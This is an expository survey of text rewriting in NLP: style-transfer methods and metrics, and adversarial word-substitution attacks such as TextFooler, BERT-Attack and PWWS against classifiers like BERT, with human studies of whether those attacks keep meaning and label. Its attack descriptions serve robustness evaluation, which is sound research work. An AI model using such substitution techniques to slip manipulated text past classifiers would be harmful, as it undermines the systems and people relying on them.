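The two definitions use different ideas of content. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), by Li, Jia and colleagues (not the group behind BERT-Attack), defines content as whatever doesn't depend on the attribute, such as which aspects of a restaurant a review discusses. By that standard, the positive soup review keeps the content of the original, because it still discusses the soup and the waiter. For Li, Jia and colleagues, c(x) in the condition c(x') = c(x) is closer to a list of topics, while for Krishna and colleagues it is everything the text claims.

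The stricter definition suits most practical uses better. A diner who wants help making her complaint more polite doesn't want the program to turn it into a compliment. Krishna and colleagues cite Pang, who similarly argues that hiding an author's identity or simplifying a text requires the meaning to stay the same. But the boundary between style and content isn't sharp. For example, "The soup was cool and the waiter gave us our privacy" describes much the same evening favourably. Krishna and colleagues also cite Eckert, one of the linguists who consider style and meaning inseparable.

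### Replacing the marked words

The method of Li and colleagues assumes that a few words or phrases carry the attribute. To find them, the program compares how often each phrase u of up to four words occurs in texts with attribute v and in the other texts:

salience of u for v = (count of u in texts with v + λ) / (count of u in the other texts + λ)

The constant λ, set to 1, prevents division by zero. Suppose "cold" occurs 89 times in negative sentences and twice in positive ones. Its salience for "negative" is 90/3 = 30. If "soup" occurs 59 times in negative sentences and 49 times in positive ones, its salience is 60/50 = 1.2. The threshold for Yelp reviews is 15, so the program deletes "cold" and keeps "soup". If the salience of "ignored" is also above the threshold, the program is left with "The soup was … and the waiter … us".

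Next, the program searches the positive reviews for a sentence with similar words left after deletion, perhaps "The soup was delicious and the waiter charmed us". In the simplest version, it fills the gaps in the original sentence with the positive words from the retrieved one ("delicious", "charmed"), which often breaks the grammar. In the full version, a recurrent network writes a new sentence from the original's remaining words and the retrieved positive words. The program repeats this with ten retrieved sentences and keeps the output with the lowest perplexity.

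According to *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019), the words left after deletion must have no style of their own, and together with the deleted words they must be enough to reconstruct the original. Li and colleagues have no pairs of sentences to learn from, so they train the network to rebuild each sentence from these two parts. They randomly swap some of the deleted phrases for similar ones (such as "was very rude" for "very rude"), so that the network learns to smooth the parts together instead of just joining them up. The only supervision is a positive or negative label on each sentence, but the Yelp collection has about 450,000 labelled sentences.

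Human raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and attribute, and an output counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three. The full method succeeded on 29% of Yelp reviews, and human rewrites succeeded on 75%. The model of Shen and colleagues succeeded on 14%, compared with 41.5% in its own evaluation. The two rates aren't comparable because the judges in that earlier evaluation had no separate requirement for grammar.

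Li and colleagues also checked their assumption about marked words against rewrites by people. When people reversed the sentiment of a Yelp review, they changed 72% of the words that the program would have deleted and kept 61% of the others. Most of the other words they changed were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience". The assumption therefore fits sentiment reasonably well, but it fits formality less well. In the formal soup review, "was" becomes "arrived" and "ignored us" becomes "paid us no attention", but neither original expression is a mark of informal writing. Li and colleagues accept that style and content don't always separate along phrase boundaries.

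The method changes a sentence's content when it deletes a phrase that carried some of that content, or when the retrieved phrases bring in something new. It rewrote "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service" as "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service". The output drops the complaint about speed and adds praise for the seating.

### Separating style from content in a latent code

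The two methods from 2017 convert a sentence into a list of numbers, z, meant to represent its content, and keep the style in a separate setting, so they don't have to choose words to delete. Generating a sentence from the same z with a different setting should change only the style.

Hu and colleagues train a generator to reconstruct real sentences, while a classifier checks that each new sentence has the requested attribute. An encoder also has to recover z, which represents the sentence's other properties, from the new sentence. This keeps those properties from changing along with the attribute. When the model was trained without the encoder check, switching the sentiment turned "the acting is bad" into "the movie is so much fun", which is no longer about acting. The full model changed "the film is strictly routine!" to "the film is full of imagination".

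This method needs few labels. Hu and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million unlabelled sentences from film reviews and varied the labelled data. When they used 2,837 labelled sentences, a separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 85.1% of the generated sentences. The figure was 70.7% with 250 labelled sentences, and 70.1% with a list of 2,700 positive and negative words and no labelled sentences. The method still produced some nonsense and some changes that nobody had requested.

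Shen and colleagues use an encoder E and a generator G. For a sentence x in style y, the rewrite in style y' is

x' = G(y', E(x, y))

The networks learn to reconstruct each sentence in its own style. At the same time, two other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish rewritten sentences from real ones in the target style, and the generator learns to produce rewrites that the discriminators classify as real. In a simpler version, a discriminator compared only the content codes of the two collections. A sentiment classifier found the intended sentiment in 48.3% of that version's outputs, compared with 78.4% for the full method.

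This method can lose content because the discriminators check whether the rewrites look like real negative reviews as a group, so only the content code ties a rewrite to its own original. For example, the method turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", which is a believable negative review of someone else. Shen and colleagues also assume that the two collections have the same distribution of content, so the method doesn't work on every pair. If the negative reviews were more often about doctors, changing a review to be about a doctor would help it pass as negative, and the networks could learn a difference in topic as if it were one of style.

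Even two collections with matching content may not be enough to determine the right transfer. Shen and colleagues give an example in which the content codes follow the same bell curve in every direction, and a style rotates them. The rotated collection looks exactly like the original, so no method can recover the rotation by comparing the two. They prove that a transfer can be recovered only if different styles produce different distributions of text.

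### Paraphrasing the style away

Krishna and colleagues wanted a method that keeps the claims of a text. When two leading systems changed the formality of texts, human judges accepted fewer than 25% of the outputs as paraphrases of the inputs. Krishna and colleagues' method, STRAP, first removes the original style and then adds the new one.

One model paraphrases every sentence in a collection, such as the plays of Shakespeare. The paraphrases tend to lose the features that identify their source. A second model then learns to turn each paraphrase back into the original line, which teaches it how to add Shakespearean features to plain text. To restyle a new sentence, the program runs both models in turn:

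x' = restyle(paraphrase(x))

Each target style needs its own restyling model, trained on unpaired text in that style. The paraphrasing model is trained on paired text. Krishna and colleagues started with 50 million pairs produced by machine translation and kept 75,000 that differed strongly in wording and word order but had similar meanings. Without this filtering, the model copied more of its input and the transfer succeeded less often.

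Paraphrasing removes much of the style but not all. On a collection of eleven styles, including tweets, the Bible and James Joyce, a classifier identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences and 42.5% of the paraphrases. Random guessing would identify about 9%. The paraphrasing step is also necessary for restyling a new sentence. When Krishna and colleagues skipped it on the formality task, the share of outputs with the right style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

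On the same task, 41.3% of STRAP's outputs were both classified as the right style by a model and rated as grammatical paraphrases by people, against 10% for the better of the two earlier systems. The method still loses content when the paraphrasing model drops a word or gets its meaning wrong. For example, "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" became "Machine made of straw" as a tweet. The restyling model can also add details typical of the target style, as when a course at Ray Hubbard became one "at the house of the Dukedom" in Shakespearean English.

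Researchers are still working on methods of this kind for language models. *RT-SFT* (2026) uses round-trip translation, into another language and back, to learn style transfer from unpaired collections of text.

### Prompting a language model

A large language model can restyle a text from an instruction and a sample of the style, without further training. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) includes such a prompt, which was used to prepare training data by having Qwen3-30B rewrite reasoning by Google's Gemini in Qwen's own style. The prompt gives Gemini's reasoning as the chain of events to keep, adds a style sample of up to 500 characters, and asks for a rewrite that copies the sample's style but not its text. The rewrite must also reach the same final answer, which is a weak check on content because a model can reach the same answer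 by different steps. The researchers had to reword the prompt for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't follow the original instructions well.

Pauli and colleagues collected human ratings of prompted rewrites. They had GPT-4o-mini make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences formal. Depending on the task, people rated the change of style as at least fair in 88% to 100% of the 400 rewrites. The experiment doesn't show how often prompting loses content, because Pauli and colleagues added an error to half of the rewrites to test automatic measures.

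### Three measures that pull against each other

Studies of style transfer usually report transfer accuracy, content preservation and fluency. Transfer accuracy is the share of outputs that a style classifier assigns to the target style. Most studies measure content preservation by the output's similarity to either the original or a human rewrite. Many measure fluency by perplexity. Krishna and colleagues replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on human judgements of grammar, because an unnatural sentence made of common words can have a low perplexity.

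The table scores four outputs for a request to make the soup review formal. The scores are invented.

| Output | Target style | Similarity to original | Fluent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us (a copy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| We thank you for your correspondence (a stock sentence) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The soup cold arrived, and our waiter us disregarded | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
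| The soup arrived cold, and our waiter paid us no attention | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

Copying gets the highest possible similarity score because the output is identical to the original. The copy is also as fluent as the original, so it fails only on style. The last output is the best of the four, but it scores lower on similarity than the copy because its wording is different, even though its claims are the same. Any system that changes the style must therefore lose some similarity.

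Li and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing the threshold for deleting words. A lower threshold removes more of the original, so the outputs match the target attribute more often but keep less of the wording. Pauli and colleagues found the same trade-off in human ratings of one set of sentiment transfers, where outputs with a stronger change of sentiment tended to get lower ratings for content, with a correlation of −0.34. For a set of formality transfers, the correlation was +0.39. This fits the view that changing sentiment damages content in a way that changing formality doesn't, though the two sets also came from different systems and raters.

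Combining the three measures can hide a complete failure. Suppose a system returns the copy for half of all requests and the stock sentence for the other half. Its averages are 0.50 for style, 0.55 for similarity and 1 for fluency, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.65. Yet it has never restyled anything. Krishna and colleagues instead multiply the scores for each output and then take the average:

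score = average over all outputs of (style × similarity × fluency)

Averaging the products gives the system (0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05. Krishna and colleagues tested a similar system on real formality data. It either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. By the geometric mean, it scored 58.9 and narrowly beat two serious systems, which scored 58.7 and 58.5. By the average of products, it scored 7.3, while the serious systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed had combined the measures for each output separately.

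### Whether the measures agree with people

Researchers test an automatic measure by correlating its scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the scores are unrelated to the ratings.

Style classifiers can agree well with people, but not on every dataset. When Li and colleagues compared several systems, the correlation between classifier scores and human ratings of the attribute was 0.99 on Yelp and −0.04 on Amazon product reviews. Some kinds of Amazon product had almost only positive or almost only negative reviews, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise products and became unreliable when a system wrote a negative review of a product that people usually praise. Classifiers may also favour systems trained with a similar classifier. One classifier found the intended sentiment in 83.5% of the outputs of Hu and colleagues' model and 78.4%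 of Shen and colleagues', although human judges rated the two about equally good overall. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the sentiment classifier that guides Hu and colleagues' model during training.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings for sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and for removing toxic language in English and Hindi. The outputs came from three prompted language models and from older systems trained for the task. GPT-4's ratings of style correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 to 0.61 for a trained classifier. The correlations for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, were only −0.17 to 0.20, so a language model that can follow a rating instruction isn't necessarily a reliable judge.

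Content is harder to measure, because a similarity score doesn't depend on which change someone asked for. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the usual tests hide this problem. When an ordinary system's rewrite loses the content, it often also looks very different from the original, so a similarity score can be correctly low just because of how different the rewrite looks. To separate the two, they built a test set of 500 rewrites. Each original has one rewrite that changes the style strongly but keeps the content, and another that stays close to the wording but contains an error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful positive version has the "Great Presidents" of both countries strengthening their ties over lunch. The other version has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

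The table shows correlations with human ratings of content. For ordinary outputs, they are averages over five existing datasets.

| Measure of content preservation | Ordinary outputs | Test set with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity model) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
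| Word probabilities, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Unlike the similarity measures, the last two take the requested style into account. The judge sees the original, the requested style and the output, and rates the content on a five-point scale. The method based on word probabilities is Pauli and colleagues' own. It asks how likely a language model would be to write each word of the output under three different instructions:

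content score = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

Here n is the number of words, and the three probabilities come from instructions to rewrite the original in the new style, to paraphrase it and to repeat it. In the formal soup review, "soup" is likely under the instruction to repeat and "arrived" is likely under the instruction to be formal, so neither lowers the score much. If the output mentioned a cockroach, the word "cockroach" would be improbable under all three instructions. The method was worse than the judge at finding the planted errors, and its correlation on the sentiment examples was close to zero.

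Similarity measures scored low partly because the test set pairs strong rewording with faithful content. On ordinary outputs, they did about as well as the judge. But the low scores show that a good correlation on ordinary outputs is no evidence that a measure will detect a small factual error in a fluent, close rewrite, which is also the kind of error a reader is most likely to miss.

The results of Mukherjee and colleagues are less favourable to language models as judges of content. They write that GPT-4 agreed with people better than traditional measures did, but their results are mixed. GPT-4 correlated with human ratings more strongly than cosine similarity did in three of the five combinations of task and language, and less strongly in two, including English sentiment transfer (0.42 against 0.54). On that task, GPT-4 did better when only the ranking of the outputs counts (0.36 against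 0.27). The two studies don't contradict each other, since Mukherjee and colleagues used real outputs without planted errors. But neither study supports replacing human raters with a language model without first comparing their ratings on the task at hand.

Fluency was the hardest to measure automatically. GPT-2's perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.17 or less in all five settings. GPT-4 correlated with them at 0.37 to 0.43 on sentiment transfer, but only at 0.16 and 0.17 on removing toxic language.

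## Checking closeness, fluency and the true label

Each kind of rewrite must meet its own conditions, which a researcher has to check separately. Most of these conditions depend on how people read the text.

| Kind of rewrite | Condition | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | the prediction changes | run the target model |
| | the true label stays | readers label the rewrite |
| Counterfactual explanation | the model gives the desired label | run the target model |
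| | the edit has no unnecessary parts | restore the original words one at a time and run the model again |
| Counterfactual training data | the true label changes | readers label the rewrite |
| Style transfer | the content stays | readers compare the two texts |
| | the style changes | readers judge the style |

Human readers are slow and expensive, so most studies use automatic measures instead. A similarity score checks meaning, a grammar checker or perplexity checks fluency, and a second classifier checks the true label. Experiments since 2020, mostly on synonym attacks, have found large gaps between these measures and human judgments.

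### Three questions to ask readers

A researcher can ask readers whether two texts are similar, whether they mean the same thing, or which label the rewrite should get. The answers can differ. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter adored us" keeps eight of the soup review's nine words, so many readers would call the two sentences similar even though they describe the waiter's behavior quite differently.

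Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn that people tend to rate sentences as similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. A ready-made questionnaire on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, uses a similarity scale that ends at "Highly Similar". This wording favors synonym attacks, which leave most words unchanged. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning".

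Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that keeping a text's meaning is also different from keeping its label. A rewrite can keep both, only one of them, or neither.

| | True label stays | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays** | "cold" becomes "chilly" in the soup review | "why" becomes "wherefore", when the task is to date the English |
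| **Meaning changes** | "cold" becomes "burnt" in the soup review | "cold" becomes "hot" and "ignored" becomes "welcomed" |

Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

For most tasks, though, asking readers whether the meaning is the same is a stricter test than asking them for the label. A classifier that labels the review with the burnt soup positive has made a mistake, even though the rewrite isn't a paraphrase. Someone who only wants to show such a mistake can just ask readers for the label. Anyone who claims that the model fails on paraphrases, or who is testing style transfer, has to ask about meaning too.

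### Four constraints and a stricter attack

Morris and colleagues group the constraints on an adversarial rewrite into four types and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" violates semantics because it changes the line's meaning. "Shall I compares thee" violates grammaticality. Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" for "summer's", violates overlap, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but violates non-suspicion, because a reader may guess that someone has altered the line.

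An attacker doesn't always need all four. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but someone distributing an illegal PDF may not care whether readers notice the changes, because the readers want the document anyway.

Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks whose developers claimed they met these constraints, TextFooler and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful rewrites and collected ten ratings of whether each one kept the original meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's averaged 2.70.

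A low rating can mean that the rewrite changed the text's true label. For example, TextFooler rewrote a critic's praise for a film, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", as "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also label the new version negative, in which case the classifier was right and the attack failed.

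Morris and colleagues tested grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker. It found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic search's. Some were errors people rarely make. The checker flagged "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 294 times in the rewrites and 20 times in the originals.

In one test of whether rewrites look suspicious, people read a mix of original film-review sentences and TextFooler's rewrites and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspected 57% of the rewrites and 19% of the originals.

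Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search but stricter filters. To set the filter on single words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. (They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' own description gives 0.7.) With that minimum fixed, they generated rewrites at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning had survived. TFAdjusted uses a different sentence encoder from TextFooler, so the two attacks' sentence thresholds aren't comparable. They also used LanguageTool to reject any replacement that introduced an error.

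The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT. The last three rows show TFAdjusted with one filter removed at a time.

| Attack | IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
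| without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

On two inference datasets, success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The remaining rewrites were better. The average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on the sentences. People now identified altered sentences with 58.8% accuracy. Yelp's average was still just below the pass mark of 4, and an average above 4 doesn't mean every rewrite reached it.

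The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB as often as the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98. IMDB reviews are long, so replacing a few words probably changes their embeddings very little. The sentence threshold reduced the attack's success more on single sentences, where each word is a larger share of the text.

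Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. A threshold of 0.9 almost certainly removes some good substitutes along with the bad ones, and both removals lower the success rate. The experiment does show that most of TextFooler's reported success depended on loose filters, and that real adversarial examples exist. For example, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead, and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive.

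Loose filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic search's because its filters were more lenient, not because its greedy search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 film-review sentences with identical filters. With TextFooler's filters, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% and the genetic search on 95.0%. With the strict filters, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search was slightly more successful but used more than 3,000 queries per text, against fewer than 80 for the greedy search. (The 91.1% doesn't match the 86.6% in the table above for what seems to be the same attack, and Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

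Finally, Morris and colleagues tested whether better rewrites make better training data. From the 9,595 training sentences in the film-review set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT five times on each combination. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack. TextFooler's set was about nine times as large, so the difference in accuracy may come from the number of examples as well as their quality.

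### What the automatic filters miss

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines the word replacements themselves. It starts with PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from the thesaurus WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS can therefore replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits the sense, or with "urge", which belongs to another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

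Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each original word in 4,140 successful attacks on a news classifier. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in that sense and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

Attacks that use embeddings or BERT start from even less suitable lists of candidate words. Among 30 candidates for a word, the embedding space used by TextFooler produced an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. BERT produced 0.08 to 0.14 synonyms in the right sense, depending on whether its input included the original word, and almost as many antonyms. On average, more than 27 of the 30 candidates were neither other forms of the original word nor listed in WordNet as its synonyms or antonyms.

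These figures undermine the assumption that these attacks preserve meaning because they use synonyms, but they don't show that 80% of the attacks are invalid. WordNet is a strict standard, and a word it doesn't list as a synonym may still fit. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the unlisted candidates. An attack also needs only the true label to stay the same, and a news report about football is still a sports story even if one of its verbs makes no sense.

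The filters meant to catch bad candidates were weak. Chiang and Lee first tested how well the cosine similarity between two words separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, because the makers of this embedding space had pushed antonyms apart, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, which means that those forms tend to be closer to the original word than true synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes like "film" to "films", the kind of change Chiang and Lee often saw in TFAdjusted's output.

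Sentence similarity did worse. They replaced up to ten words per news text and measured the similarity to the original with TextFooler's encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when they inserted random common words, the average stayed above roughly 0.80, while the thresholds used in attacks are often around 0.85 or lower. The score therefore can't be relied on to rank "chilly" above "hot" in the soup review, even though "chilly" keeps the complaint and "hot" removes half of it.

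The grammar checker also misses errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text, less than a quarter of those introduced. TFAdjusted's reported rate of new grammatical errors is zero, but LanguageTool both filtered the rewrites and counted the errors. The true rate must be higher if the attack favours changes that the checker misses.

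### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest survey of readers, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They showed 378 people more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some rewritten by one of nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants first saw texts one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, said whether it was grammatical, and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other rewrites beside their originals and rated whether each rewrite kept the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes"). It makes sense to collect the labels first, because a reader who has just seen the original may repeat its label.

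| Attack | How it works | Readers gave the original's label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | evolutionary search | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | greedy search | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | greedy search | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | evolutionary search | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | greedy search | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
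| PSO | evolutionary search | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| Unaltered reviews | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers gave 28% of all rewrites a different label from the original's. Readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. For the first four attacks in the table, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant.

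Those four attacks show that a rewrite can keep its label even when its meaning changes. Readers labelled TextFooler's rewrites almost as accurately as ordinary reviews, yet rated their preservation of meaning at 2.47, about halfway between "Somehow" and "Almost". TextFooler is therefore a reasonably good test of whether a sentiment classifier makes mistakes, but a poor source of paraphrases. This also explains how Jin and colleagues could find that readers' labels for TextFooler's rewrites mostly matched those of the originals, while Morris and colleagues found that readers doubted whether the meaning had survived.

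By contrast, readers were less suspicious of rewrites from BAE and CLARE than of most others, but they chose the original label only slightly more than half the time. Both methods take their replacements from a masked language model, and its fluent suggestions may hide a change in the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared rewrites that changed from 5% to 40% of the words, and found no correlation between the share of changed words and the chance that readers still gave the text its original label. Larger edits did make a text less clear and more suspicious. Limiting edit distance can therefore make rewrites less noticeable, but someone still has to check whether the label has changed.

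Overall, readers suspected 60% of the rewrites, close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler. They picked out 45% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and 52% in the later questions, when they knew how many to look for. Their level of English made no difference to the labels, though people with professional proficiency were more suspicious than either native speakers or people with limited English.

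The results on grammar are harder to trust. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers more often suspected texts without grammatical errors than texts with them, and reported fewer errors when more words had been changed. CLARE had the most errors when readers saw its rewrites alone and the fewest when they compared them with the originals, and the reverse was true of BERT-Attack. Readers answered whether a text *respects* the rules of grammar, so a "yes" means it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, all these oddities would disappear, but Dyrmishi and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. When comparing rewrites with the originals, readers instead answered whether the rewrite introduced errors, and they said yes for 40.6% of rewrites.

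### How many attacks survive a check of the label

AdvGLUE is a test set of adversarial examples for five language tasks, including sentiment, duplicate questions and inference. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built from 14 kinds of attack, with paid workers checking the output of the automatic ones. Each worker first had to label at least 85% of a set of practice texts correctly. Five workers then labelled each rewrite, which stayed in the test set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

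Few attacks survived filtering. TextFooler fooled the classifiers on 95.4% of film-review sentences before filtering, but only 9.0% yielded a rewrite that passed. For BERT-Attack, the rate fell from 39.8% to 4.0%. The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or also mislead human readers.

That summary overstates the problem, because most of the rejected rewrites never reached a human reader. A program discarded those that changed more than 15% of the words and those that fooled one model but not two others. Neither fault means that the true label changed. According to the detailed account, these filters removed 60–80% of the examples. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the readers disagreed with each other, and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label.

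With the middle of each range, 100 successful attacks break down as follows:

| Outcome | Number of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Rejected automatically | 70 |
| Readers disagreed with each other | 10 or 11 |
| Readers agreed on a different label | 7 or 8 |
| Kept | 12 |

Of the 30 texts that people saw, about 60% failed. This is still a high rate, but only about a quarter of the 30 clearly had a new label. The other failures, a larger group, had no label that four readers could agree on. If these texts have no true label, they aren't adversarial examples on Freiesleben's definition.

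Part of the failure rate also comes from the voting rule. Suppose each reader independently gives an unaltered review its official label 89% of the time, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The chance that at least four out of five do so is

0.89⁵ + 5 × 0.89⁴ × 0.11 ≈ 0.90

so the rule would reject about one unaltered review in ten. At 72%, the survey's average for rewrites, only 57% would pass. Real readers don't err independently, since some texts are harder than others, but the calculation shows why a check needs unaltered texts for comparison. Without them, nobody can tell how many rejections are due to the rewriting.

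Readers agreed most on the film-review rewrites produced by TextBugger, which alters words by swapping letters or inserting spaces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.50 for TextBugger, 0.20 for TextFooler and 0.24 for BERT-Attack. This is probably because a reader can mentally correct "hu ge" to "huge", whereas a badly chosen synonym gives no hint of the word it replaced.

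### Choosing a judge for label flips

The right judge for a counterfactual depends on its purpose. For an explanation, the flip rate has to be measured with the target model. For training data, the true label has to change, and any model that judges this is a substitute for human readers. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case and defines the flip rate as the share of rewrites whose label from a judge differs from the original's true label.

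They had five language models write counterfactuals, using two prompting methods, and compared a range of judges. Some judges were the model that wrote the counterfactuals or a closely related one. Others were unrelated language models or small classifiers trained on the task. They also recruited 90 native English speakers to label 45 counterfactuals from each model, method and dataset.

The table shows results for one set of rewrites, which Qwen2.5-14B wrote using FIZLE's guided method. In each column, all the judges assessed rewrites of the same 45 texts. The second column gives each judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, on ordinary news texts.

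| Judge | Score on ordinary news | Flip rate: news topics | Flip rate: film reviews | Flip rate: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (wrote the rewrites) | 82.8 | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 78.3 | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 95.1 | 27% | 87% | 73% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 94.7 | 27% | 87% | 58% |
| Phi-4 (unrelated) | 80.5 | 71% | 93% | 87% |
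| Mistral Large (unrelated) | 79.9 | 62% | 93% | 82% |
| People | – | 84% | 58% | 100% |

On news topics, the method appears to fail with BERT as the judge but to succeed fairly well with Phi-4. The two classifiers trained on the task were the most accurate on ordinary news, but their labels for the rewrites differed most from people's. Accuracy on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge. A counterfactual often mixes signs of both labels, which ordinary texts rarely do.

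The true label of a rewrite can be unclear. Asked to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 70B produced a story in which the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market, while still beating the New York Mets. One judging model considered both sports and business before choosing business. Readers could reasonably choose either, or say that the text has no proper label.

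*Truth or Twist?* concludes that the best judges are language models unrelated to the writer and not trained on the task. It bases this on how often each kind of judge came closest to the human flip rate and how often it came furthest from it. The ratio of closest to furthest was 2.17 for these language models and 0.54 for classifiers trained on the task. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points, so the paper recommends keeping humans involved.

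The ranking depends on the human labels, and there are reasons to doubt them. Participants reported a changed label for 100% of the inference rewrites in all ten combinations of model and method, which is implausible for output of such varied quality. For film reviews, their flip rates ranged from 42% to 73% and averaged 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The instructions may partly explain these results. They described the study as being about how people simulate a model's behaviour, so some participants may have chosen the label they expected a model to give instead of their own. The published results do not include labels for unaltered texts, which would show how accurately these participants labelled ordinary examples.

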